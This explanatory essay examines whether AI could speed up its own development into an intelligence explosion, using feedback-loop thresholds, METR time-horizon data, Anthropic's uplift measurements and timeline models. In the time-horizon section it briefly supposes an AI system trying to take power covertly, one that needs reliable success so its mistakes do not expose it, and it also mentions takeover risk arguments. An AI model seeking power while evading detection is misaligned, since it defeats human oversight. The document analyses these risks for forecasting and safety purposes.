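If each step takes at least some fixed minimum time, only finitely many steps can happen before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date, however steeply f rises. A vertical asymptote requires the step times to shrink so fast that their sum is finite, while the gains still add up to infinity.

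Whether capability reaches infinity in finite time depends far more on how quickly the generations get shorter than on how much each one adds. If the first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into six months, so adding one unit of capability each time is enough to reach infinity. If the second instead takes a half of three months, the third a third, the fourth a quarter and so on, the generation time still approaches zero, but the total time grows without limit, so capability does not reach infinity in finite time.

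The absence of an asymptote is not very reassuring, though. If f(A) = A² again, A starts at 10 and each generation lasts three months, then A reaches infinity after about nine days in the continuous equation, with three months as the unit of time. With steps, A is 110 after three months, 12,210 after six, about 150 million after nine and about 2 × 10^16 after a year.

Several different processes currently set the generation time. Ord's examples range from seconds for an agent that rewrites the software around itself, to months for better ways of training models, to decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Chan and colleagues identify training runs, which can take three months or more, as the most important slow process in AI research. Some experiments also take a long time no matter how many researchers there are.

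Developers can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving the same model with further training instead of starting from scratch, and by using better algorithms to reach a given level of capability in a shorter run. But an efficiency gain used to shorten a run can't also be used to make the model more capable. Quick improvements to a fixed model probably also run out, as Ord argues for an agent that keeps redesigning its own software. He thinks each kind of loop could get substantially faster, but considers it very unlikely that generation times could approach zero.

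If generation time reaches a floor and each generation improves on the last by a constant percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases. Progress is exponential at first, at a pace that human researchers set. It then speeds up as AI takes over more of the work and shortens each generation. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again but much faster. Finally, it levels off as the technology approaches some limit. Only the second phase resembles the curves with a vertical asymptote.

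This also makes early signs harder to identify. A measure of capability could grow 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the month after, and so on indefinitely without an asymptote, although many people would see the beginnings of one in those first three months. In Ord's general model, no measurement over a limited period can establish whether an asymptote lies ahead, because that depends on how progress behaves at every later level. He suggests that companies report their generation times, which would at least show whether the cycle was getting shorter.

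### Do the risk arguments need an asymptote?

None of the five risk arguments depends on capability reaching infinity, or even growing faster than exponentially. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster but doesn't otherwise change the course of progress. A decade of advances would then arrive every year, which could easily be too fast for safety research, company decisions and new laws to keep up.

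The argument about sudden takeover depends on whether a lead gives one company a decisive advantage. At ten times the old pace, a six-month lead equals five years of earlier progress. Whether that is decisive depends on what those five years would have brought, not on whether the growth curve has a vertical asymptote. The misuse argument doesn't require an asymptote either, because a long period of fast progress could also outpace slow defences. The gradual disempowerment argument doesn't require progress to accelerate.

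An asymptote isn't enough for a catastrophe either, because it may only reflect how progress is measured. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which goes to infinity when the system stops making mistakes. That might mean only that the system has become completely reliable at bookkeeping. METR's time horizon could behave similarly if a system learned to do every task of the kind in the test but still lacked other human abilities.

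The limits in this section affect the risk arguments mainly by determining how fast and how large a burst of progress could be. A shortage of compute for experiments could hold progress to a few times its old pace, which would considerably weaken the case for a sudden takeover. A minimum time between model generations would help less. If each generation takes three months and progress is ten times faster than before, every new model contains two and a half years of advances at the old pace. Ord warns that such large jumps could deprive society of the chance to learn from the failures of moderately powerful systems. Garfinkel expected gradual progress to provide these warnings.

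## How much AI speeds up AI research today

AI companies already use their own models for research, so the feedback loop that Good described exists in some form. But if each new model makes research only a little more productive, the pace of progress still depends mainly on how many people companies hire and how many chips they buy.

### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the loop by multiplying three terms. Progress accelerates without more people or chips if

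return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and so have the companies' staff and number of AI chips, so r is roughly ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

For the last term, they compare models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the compute used to train them. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or about 4.5 points when compute doubles. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute. The condition then becomes

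1 × (response of research effort) × 6.5 > 1

so one extra ECI point has to add about 15 per cent to research effort (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

With a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency makes further progress so much harder that research effort also has to double to keep up the same percentage growth. The doubling also makes AI about 4.5 ECI points better. Progress speeds up if that improvement more than doubles research effort, but if it less than doubles it, progress slows unless companies hire more people or buy more chips.

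Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they make a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. A year later, Anthropic's researchers reported that AI let them produce about four times as much. If research effort grew fourfold over 16 points, the response per point is

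ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 per cent. Multiplying the three terms gives 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to multiply research effort almost twelvefold.

### How much the result depends on the assumptions

The strength of the loop depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure from 2024 for the first stage of training, but they cite others ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows the strength of the loop for each estimate, with the growth of research inputs held at threefold a year and the reported uplift at fourfold.

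| Annual growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | First training stage, small models | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 3-fold | First training stage, as in the main calculation | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | Whole process of building a model | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | Whole process, a higher estimate | 2.10 | 1.18 |

The last row is above the threshold. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold is about 7 per cent more research effort per ECI point, and the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's researchers reported would exceed it.

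Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the return. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this compute out because they don't know how much companies spend on it compared with staff and experiments. They also say their efficiency estimate dates from before companies used coding agents much.

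The figure of 6.5 is probably too high for an explosion on fixed hardware, because the most important past improvements in algorithms helped mainly at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is efficiency and T is training compute. Once efficiency exceeds what the available compute can exploit, further gains add nothing until the company gets more chips. The response of capability to efficiency then falls to zero, and so does the strength of the loop, however useful AI is to researchers.

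The fourfold uplift also measures only people's work, which is one of several inputs to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has the same weight in research effort, making everyone four times as productive raises total effort by only 59 per cent (4^(1/3) ≈ 1.59). That is about 3 per cent per ECI point, and it reduces the strength of the loop from 0.56 to 0.19.

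They also suggest a way to estimate the response of research effort without asking people how productive they feel. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, this response equals γS, where S is the share of R&D spending that goes on running AI systems as researchers and γ measures how far better AI researchers can make up for having fewer of them. Estimates from 2023 imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so one extra ECI point has the same effect as 16 to 35 per cent more AI researchers. If γ is 0.3, companies would have to spend about half their R&D budgets on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, while if it is 0.15, even the whole budget would fall slightly short.

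This makes the threshold look quite distant, but the estimates of γ combine two studies of different tasks, and no company publishes S. OpenAI's 100-fold increase doesn't determine S either, because a share that grew 100-fold can't have started above 1 per cent but could have ended at almost any value.

Cunningham and colleagues think the response of research effort is rising, noting that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points can hide such a change. Suppose, for illustration, that the first eight points raised uplift to 1.3-fold and the next eight raised it to fourfold. Each point in the second half would then have added about 14 per cent, just below the 15 per cent threshold, even though the average is still 9 per cent. An average below 15 per cent is therefore only moderately reassuring.

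### Trials and surveys

The assumption that AI gave engineers no clear advantage in early 2025 rests largely on a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent longer), according to a later update (METR 2026). The developers had thought AI was helping them, and on average they overestimated how much time it saved them by about 40 percentage points.

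METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by 18 per cent for the original developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the largest reduction in either is 38 per cent, which would make developers about 1.6 times as fast.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding problems that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people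 less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR thinks the true gains were larger than it measured, which seems likely. But the trial can't show how much larger, so it can't confirm a fourfold uplift or rule one out for the heaviest users.

Surveys don't have this problem because nobody has to give up AI to answer one, but they depend on people's ability to imagine working without it. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable AI made respondents' work. One question was how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them. The median answers to these three questions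 were between 1.4 and 2.

AI can save a lot of time on a task without adding much value. In METR's example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken far longer but matters little to the project. Without AI, the researcher would probably not have built it at all. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation concerns how much sooner better algorithms arrive, so it requires a measure closer to value than to time saved.

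Even the value figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. Two of them had public results that METR could see, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also over-represent people with strong views on AI.

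Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and they expected a multiplier of 2.5 by March 2027. The multiplier grew by 54 per cent in the first year, but they expected it to grow by only 25 per cent in the second. If AI capability improves as much in both years, they are predicting a smaller gain per ECI point. This is weak evidence against Cunningham and colleagues' view that the response of research effort is rising, because few people are good at forecasting their own productivity.

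Their estimate depends only modestly on the starting point. If AI already gave a 1.3-fold uplift in early 2025, the rise to fourfold works out at about 7 per cent per ECI point. If AI instead slowed people down as much as it did in METR's first trial, the figure is about 10 per cent.

### Code written, tasks finished and progress gained

The highest figures for uplift come from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

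Some of the extra code also does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic wouldn't have assigned an engineer to the problem for four years, so the gain in value is much smaller than the gain in speed. People also have to review the additional code, and Anthropic reports that their reviews have become a bottleneck.

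The fourfold uplift in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, as without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded some low-value extra work. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings about self-reports. Cunningham and colleagues also count ECI points using a different model from the one in the poll, so 16 is only roughly the right divisor.

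The improvement is easier to verify on well-defined research tasks. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training runs.

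Anthropic also let a group of agents run a whole project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the question and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's large commercial models. The direct contribution to better AI systems was much smaller than the scores suggest.

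Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. It preferred Opus 4.5's choice 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent. But the researchers had chosen badly in these cases, and in 127 others where the researcher's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. Models are clearly improving at this, but the results don't suggest that they could direct Anthropic's research better than its staff do.

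Other evidence is also mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite company tests in which models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours on optimisation tasks, but failed most complex debugging problems. They also cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly, and another that examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution.

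In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research AI performs. The index rates each kind of work from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no person in the loop. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AL3 means that AI does large parts of the work under close direction, and AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading", means that it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

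In February 2026, Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D. By August it led 26 per cent, and more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, though none had reached AL5.

The index relies heavily on Claude's own judgement. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Sampling tasks from July may raise the score, because by then staff had presumably taken on more of the work that AI does well.

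A 26 per cent share does not translate directly into a faster pace. If the shares in the index correspond to shares of staff time, and supervising Claude takes no time, removing 26 per cent of the work would make research 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, AI would also have to cut the time people spend on the remaining work by about a third. This is quite possible when AI collaborates on nearly all of it, but the index doesn't measure time saved.

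The number of agents is also a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time in August. They probably outnumber the staff several times over, so if each contributed as much as an employee, research would be many times faster.

### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

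This is compatible with the March poll, in which researchers reported a fourfold gain. With labour's weight at one third, a fourfold gain in labour amounts to about a 1.6-fold gain for research as a whole, and the reported gain is probably somewhat exaggerated.

Anthropic's judgement is more relevant to the threshold than the poll is, because it concerns research as a whole. If research effort has at most doubled over 16 ECI points, the response per point is at most ln 2 / 16 ≈ 0.043. With the other values unchanged, the strength of the loop is then at most 0.28, about half what Cunningham and colleagues' calculation implies.

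Research effort may have grown more than the pace of research, though, because extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6 in Jones's equation, doubling the pace takes about 3.2 times as much effort, and the limit on the loop's strength rises to 0.47. If efficiency also grows tenfold a year, the limit rises to 0.98. Anthropic's judgement makes it unlikely that the loop has reached the threshold, but doesn't rule it out for every plausible set of numbers.

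It is also a company's judgement of its own work, and METR has criticised the reasoning behind an earlier one. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objects to the survey evidence because people answer such questions very inaccurately. It also says the report overlooks the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. This second criticism matters more for the risk arguments, because a threefold increase in pace, with people still choosing the experiments, would leave a third as much time for safety research between one level of capability and the next.

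A test of whether the pace has doubled also differs from Cunningham and colleagues' condition, because it compares research with AI to research without it, while the condition concerns how much the next improvement in AI will add. A company could triple its pace with today's models and gain little from their successors, while another that is only 1.5 times as fast could speed up by 20 per cent with every additional ECI point.

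### Burtsev's reproduction number

The distinction between fast progress and progress that feeds on itself is central to Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, which borrows an idea from epidemiology. A disease spreads if each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev asks whether a small improvement in AI leads to a larger or smaller one in the next round of development. His reproduction number is

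R_AI = χa / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit left after testing, review and integration into the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow from one round to the next if R_AI is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently found a closely related threshold. The two conditions are the same if capability in Burtsev's model is the logarithm of efficiency in Jones's equation. In that case, σ equals β, and χa equals λ times the two responses in Cunningham and colleagues' condition. The ratio χa/σ is then λ/β times those two responses, which is the product in Cunningham and colleagues' condition. Their figures therefore imply an R_AI of about 0.56.

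Burtsev's version shows more clearly why a steep rise in capability proves little about R_AI. In his model, doubling baseline research, for instance by hiring more people or buying more compute, speeds up progress but leaves R_AI unchanged, because ideas also get harder to find faster. Companies have been rapidly adding both people and compute. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic has not published how much of its models' recent improvement came from the self-improvement loop and how much from compute, data and human research.

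A company could also cross the threshold without noticing, because just above it, gains reinforce one another so weakly that progress looks much the same as before. People who expected a visible acceleration as a warning would not get one at that point.

Delay limits how fast the process can become after that. If an improvement takes time τ to increase research ability, small gains can't grow at a continuous rate above ln(R_AI)/τ, however much research the company does. With an R_AI of 1.5 and a delay of six months, a small lead over the expected path takes at least ten months to double. Halving the delay halves that minimum. Burtsev also expects σ to rise as a particular approach to AI nears its limits, which could bring R_AI back below 1 after a period of rapid growth.

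His model allows several laboratories to cross the threshold together when none would alone, because they learn from one another, hire from the same pool and sometimes use the same models. For example, four similar laboratories with an R_AI of 0.56 each would cross it if each contributed a further 0.15 to each of the others (0.56 + 3 × 0.15 = 1.01). Simply adding such a figure to Cunningham and colleagues' result would double-count some of what the laboratories learn from each other, because their estimate of efficiency growth already covers models from many developers. However, one company's internal data could miss the part of the feedback loop that runs through other laboratories.

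No published measurement directly shows how much more research people do when they get a better model. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of this. A trial comparing models one ECI point apart would have to detect a difference of about 15 per cent, which would be difficult because the confidence intervals in METR's trials were 24 to 47 percentage points wide. A company could instead give some teams its latest model and others a model that scores 4.5 points lower. With Cunningham and colleagues' values for the other terms, the loop would be at the threshold if the better model doubled the teams' research effort.

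## When advanced AI arrives and how much warning there is

Few of the risk arguments assume a particular arrival date, but the date determines how long safety researchers and governments have to prepare. A new regulator that takes four years to set up would be in place if dangerous systems arrive in ten years, but not if they arrive in three.

People might prepare more for AI risks during three years of frequent, visible failures than during twenty quiet years before a sudden catastrophe, because the failures would give them a reason to act. Garfinkel expected gradual progress to produce such failures, and some occurred in 2026. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and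 SpaceXAI supported him, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much compute this would take, so she looked for comparisons in biology. Her method had five steps:

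1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does. Carlsmith had put it at around 10^15 operations a second.
2. Turn this into several guesses about training. By the age of about 30 a person has lived for 10^9 seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 operations. Repeating the whole of evolution would take roughly 10^41. Other guesses start from a neural network comparable to the brain and ask how much data it would need.
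3. Weight the guesses to get a probability distribution for the compute required with the methods of 2020.
4. Project how much a developer will spend on a training run, how much compute a dollar will buy, and how far algorithms will have improved since 2020.
5. For each year, find the probability that

spending × compute per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ compute required

The median came out at about 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040.

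The weakest assumption is that biology is a good guide to how much compute training needs. The guesses based on a human lifetime and on evolution differ by a factor of 10^17. If the left-hand side of the condition grows tenfold every two and a half years, they imply dates more than 40 years apart, so the answer depends heavily on how a forecaster weights them. Critics could at least see this and change the weights. The method also doesn't indicate what systems will be able to do before the threshold, so it is little help in estimating how much warning there will be.

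### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon starts from what AI systems can already do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and paid skilled people to attempt most of them. They ran each AI model about eight times on each task. For every model they then fitted a curve relating its chance of success, P, to the time, t, that a person needs:

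P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The parameter b measures how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. They extended the line to estimate when the horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, which they chose partly because new employees often start to be useful after about a month. Their central estimate was mid-2029.

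The trend has since become steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024. The analysis predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending and developers can no longer scale it up so quickly.

Going from 16 hours to 167 takes

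log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

which is about 14 months if each doubling takes four months, and about 24 months if each takes seven. If a model released in April 2026 had a horizon of exactly 16 hours, a month-long horizon would arrive in about May 2027 on the faster trend and in about March 2028 on the slower one.

A system that fails half the time isn't good enough for many purposes, though. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter than those at 50 per cent. If the gap is fivefold, the same model has an 80 per cent horizon of 3.2 hours. The table also extends the fitted curve to 99 per cent.

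| Success rate | Horizon today | Doublings to 167 hours | Time at 4 months per doubling | Time at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 5.7 | 23 months | 40 months |
| 99% | about 5 minutes | 11.1 | 44 months | 78 months |

The date depends more on the required success rate than on which of the estimated doubling times is used. But the last row is only an illustration, because METR doesn't have enough short, well-tested tasks to measure a 99 per cent horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler curve, on which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. On that curve the 99 per cent horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50 per cent one, so it would be about 14 minutes today and would take 38 months to reach one month on the faster trend.

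Retrying a failed task helps less than a 50 per cent success rate suggests. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes a GPT-5 agent with a 50 per cent time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, the agent always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even ten attempts would therefore still fail on many tasks.

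The success rate that matters depends on the risk. Someone using AI to write malicious software can test each attempt and discard the failures, so a low rate may be enough. A system trying to take power without anyone noticing needs a high rate, because mistakes could expose it. On the faster trend, the table shows about two and a half years between systems completing month-long tasks 50 per cent of the time and completing them 99 per cent of the time. If harmful long-term projects follow the same pattern, systems might spend those years attempting them and sometimes failing visibly, which is the kind of warning Garfinkel had in mind.

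### What a longer horizon does and does not measure

METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is where the extrapolation starts. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, its horizon is long, but the results don't show how long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends the trend as far as a 2,000-hour work-year, follows METR's rule of leaving out models above 16 hours. This removes unreliable measurements but also the most capable models, so the fit could miss a recent change in the trend.

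Task difficulty might also not rise with length at a constant rate. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, estimating this relationship from the data instead. They found that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but otherwise rose roughly as METR assumed. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in length.

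Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth so far. But METR's tasks stop at 30 hours, and difficulty could have a second flat stretch beyond that. If tasks of 30 to 167 hours were all about equally hard for AI, a modest improvement could take the horizon from a few days to a month. If difficulty rose more steeply over that range, progress that had looked exponential for years would seem to stall.

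The human times also come from people who are new to the task. When Kwa and colleagues tested problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor 16 hours might take a maintainer between one and three. The horizon would have to double an extra 2.3 to 4.2 times to match a month of the maintainer's work, which would add 9 to 17 months on the faster trend.

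AI also does worse when a task is "messy", for instance when it involves other people or has no clear feedback. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. This seems too strong, because Kwa and colleagues found that AI improved at similar rates on the messier and less messy halves of their tasks. But even their messier tasks were much tidier than most jobs.

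Some better evidence now comes from real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and finds that the 80 per cent horizon on its real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, and people may hand harder tasks to AI as it improves, but this is still the most direct evidence that dates taken from METR's chart are too early for work of this kind.

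In November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system could have a month-long time horizon in programming and still need people to decide what to work on.

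### If compute growth slows

METR's trend line can't show what happens if developers stop adding compute so quickly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, supply the missing causes. In their model, the horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. Efficiency follows Jones's equation, but the input is compute for experiments, E, instead of researchers:

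Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If compute for training and compute for experiments both grow at rate g, then

growth rate of Y = η (1 + λ/β) g

where η is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute. Because the horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues infer that η is constant. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the horizon. A seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months, and the step from 16 to 167 hours takes about four years instead of two.

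Whitfill and colleagues checked whether η is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Straight lines with a single shared slope explained 91 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, although the trend flattened somewhat for the largest models. They call this consistent with the theory but not decisive.

They then used OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Compared with the simple trend, this delays a month-long horizon at 50 per cent success from 2029 to 2033, and one at 80 per cent success by seven years. The second delay is longer because the 80 per cent horizon is further from a month when the slowdown begins.

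This slowdown matters less under the faster recent trend. A horizon of 16 hours in April 2026 that doubles every four months reaches the 50 per cent milestone in 2027, before compute growth slows in the projections. The slowdown would still affect milestones with higher success rates or longer tasks.

The model's weakest assumption is that compute for experiments fully determines what researchers, human or AI, contribute. This assumption rules out an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, so the forecasts are not evidence against one. They are still useful for estimating how much a slowdown would delay AI if no such explosion happens.

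### Models in which AI speeds up its own development

Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework, published at Open Philanthropy in 2023, kept Cotra's idea of a compute requirement and added feedback from AI automation to AI progress. Its inputs include the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task, and how much less is needed for AI that can do a fifth of those tasks, weighted by economic value. In each simulated year, developers train bigger models, which automate more tasks. AI helps design better chips and algorithms, and the economic gains from automation attract more investment, so the next models are more capable.

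Davidson mainly estimated how long AI would take to go from automating 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to automating 100 per cent, with a median of about three years. This is more useful than a single date for judging how much warning there would be, because AI would already be changing the economy at the start of that period. The weakest part is the estimate of how much more compute is needed for 100 per cent automation than for 20 per cent. Davidson had to base it on indirect evidence, such as how animal brains vary, and a smaller gap gives a much faster takeoff.

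The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, maintains the best-known current model of this type. Its members wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development. The AI Futures Model works roughly as follows:

1. Project the growth of compute and of human research labour.
2. Combine training compute and algorithmic efficiency into effective compute.
3. Estimate how much effective compute it takes to reach Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
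4. Let AI do more of the coding as it approaches that level, and later more of the choice of experiments, which speeds up improvements in algorithms.
5. Run many simulations with different parameter values and collect the dates.

The model originally used METR's horizon for the third step, so its dates depended on whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier. Changing the parameter that controls this can move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The note's simpler model has 8 parameters instead of 33.

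In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways of estimating the level: the revenue of the leading AI company, and the speedup, or uplift, that AI gives programmers. Its forecasters give most weight to uplift. In the basic version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is U₀ today, the excess doubles every d months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, then the wait is

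d × log₂(19 / (U₀ − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2 and that the excess doubled every five months. This gives 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months, or about May 2028. The wait would be 33 months if uplift were 1.2, and 13 months if it were 4, the figure from Anthropic's survey. Under this formula, the dispute about self-reported productivity changes the wait by more than a year and a half.

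All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters took as mildly encouraging. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The agreement would be stronger evidence if people with different views had chosen the parameters.

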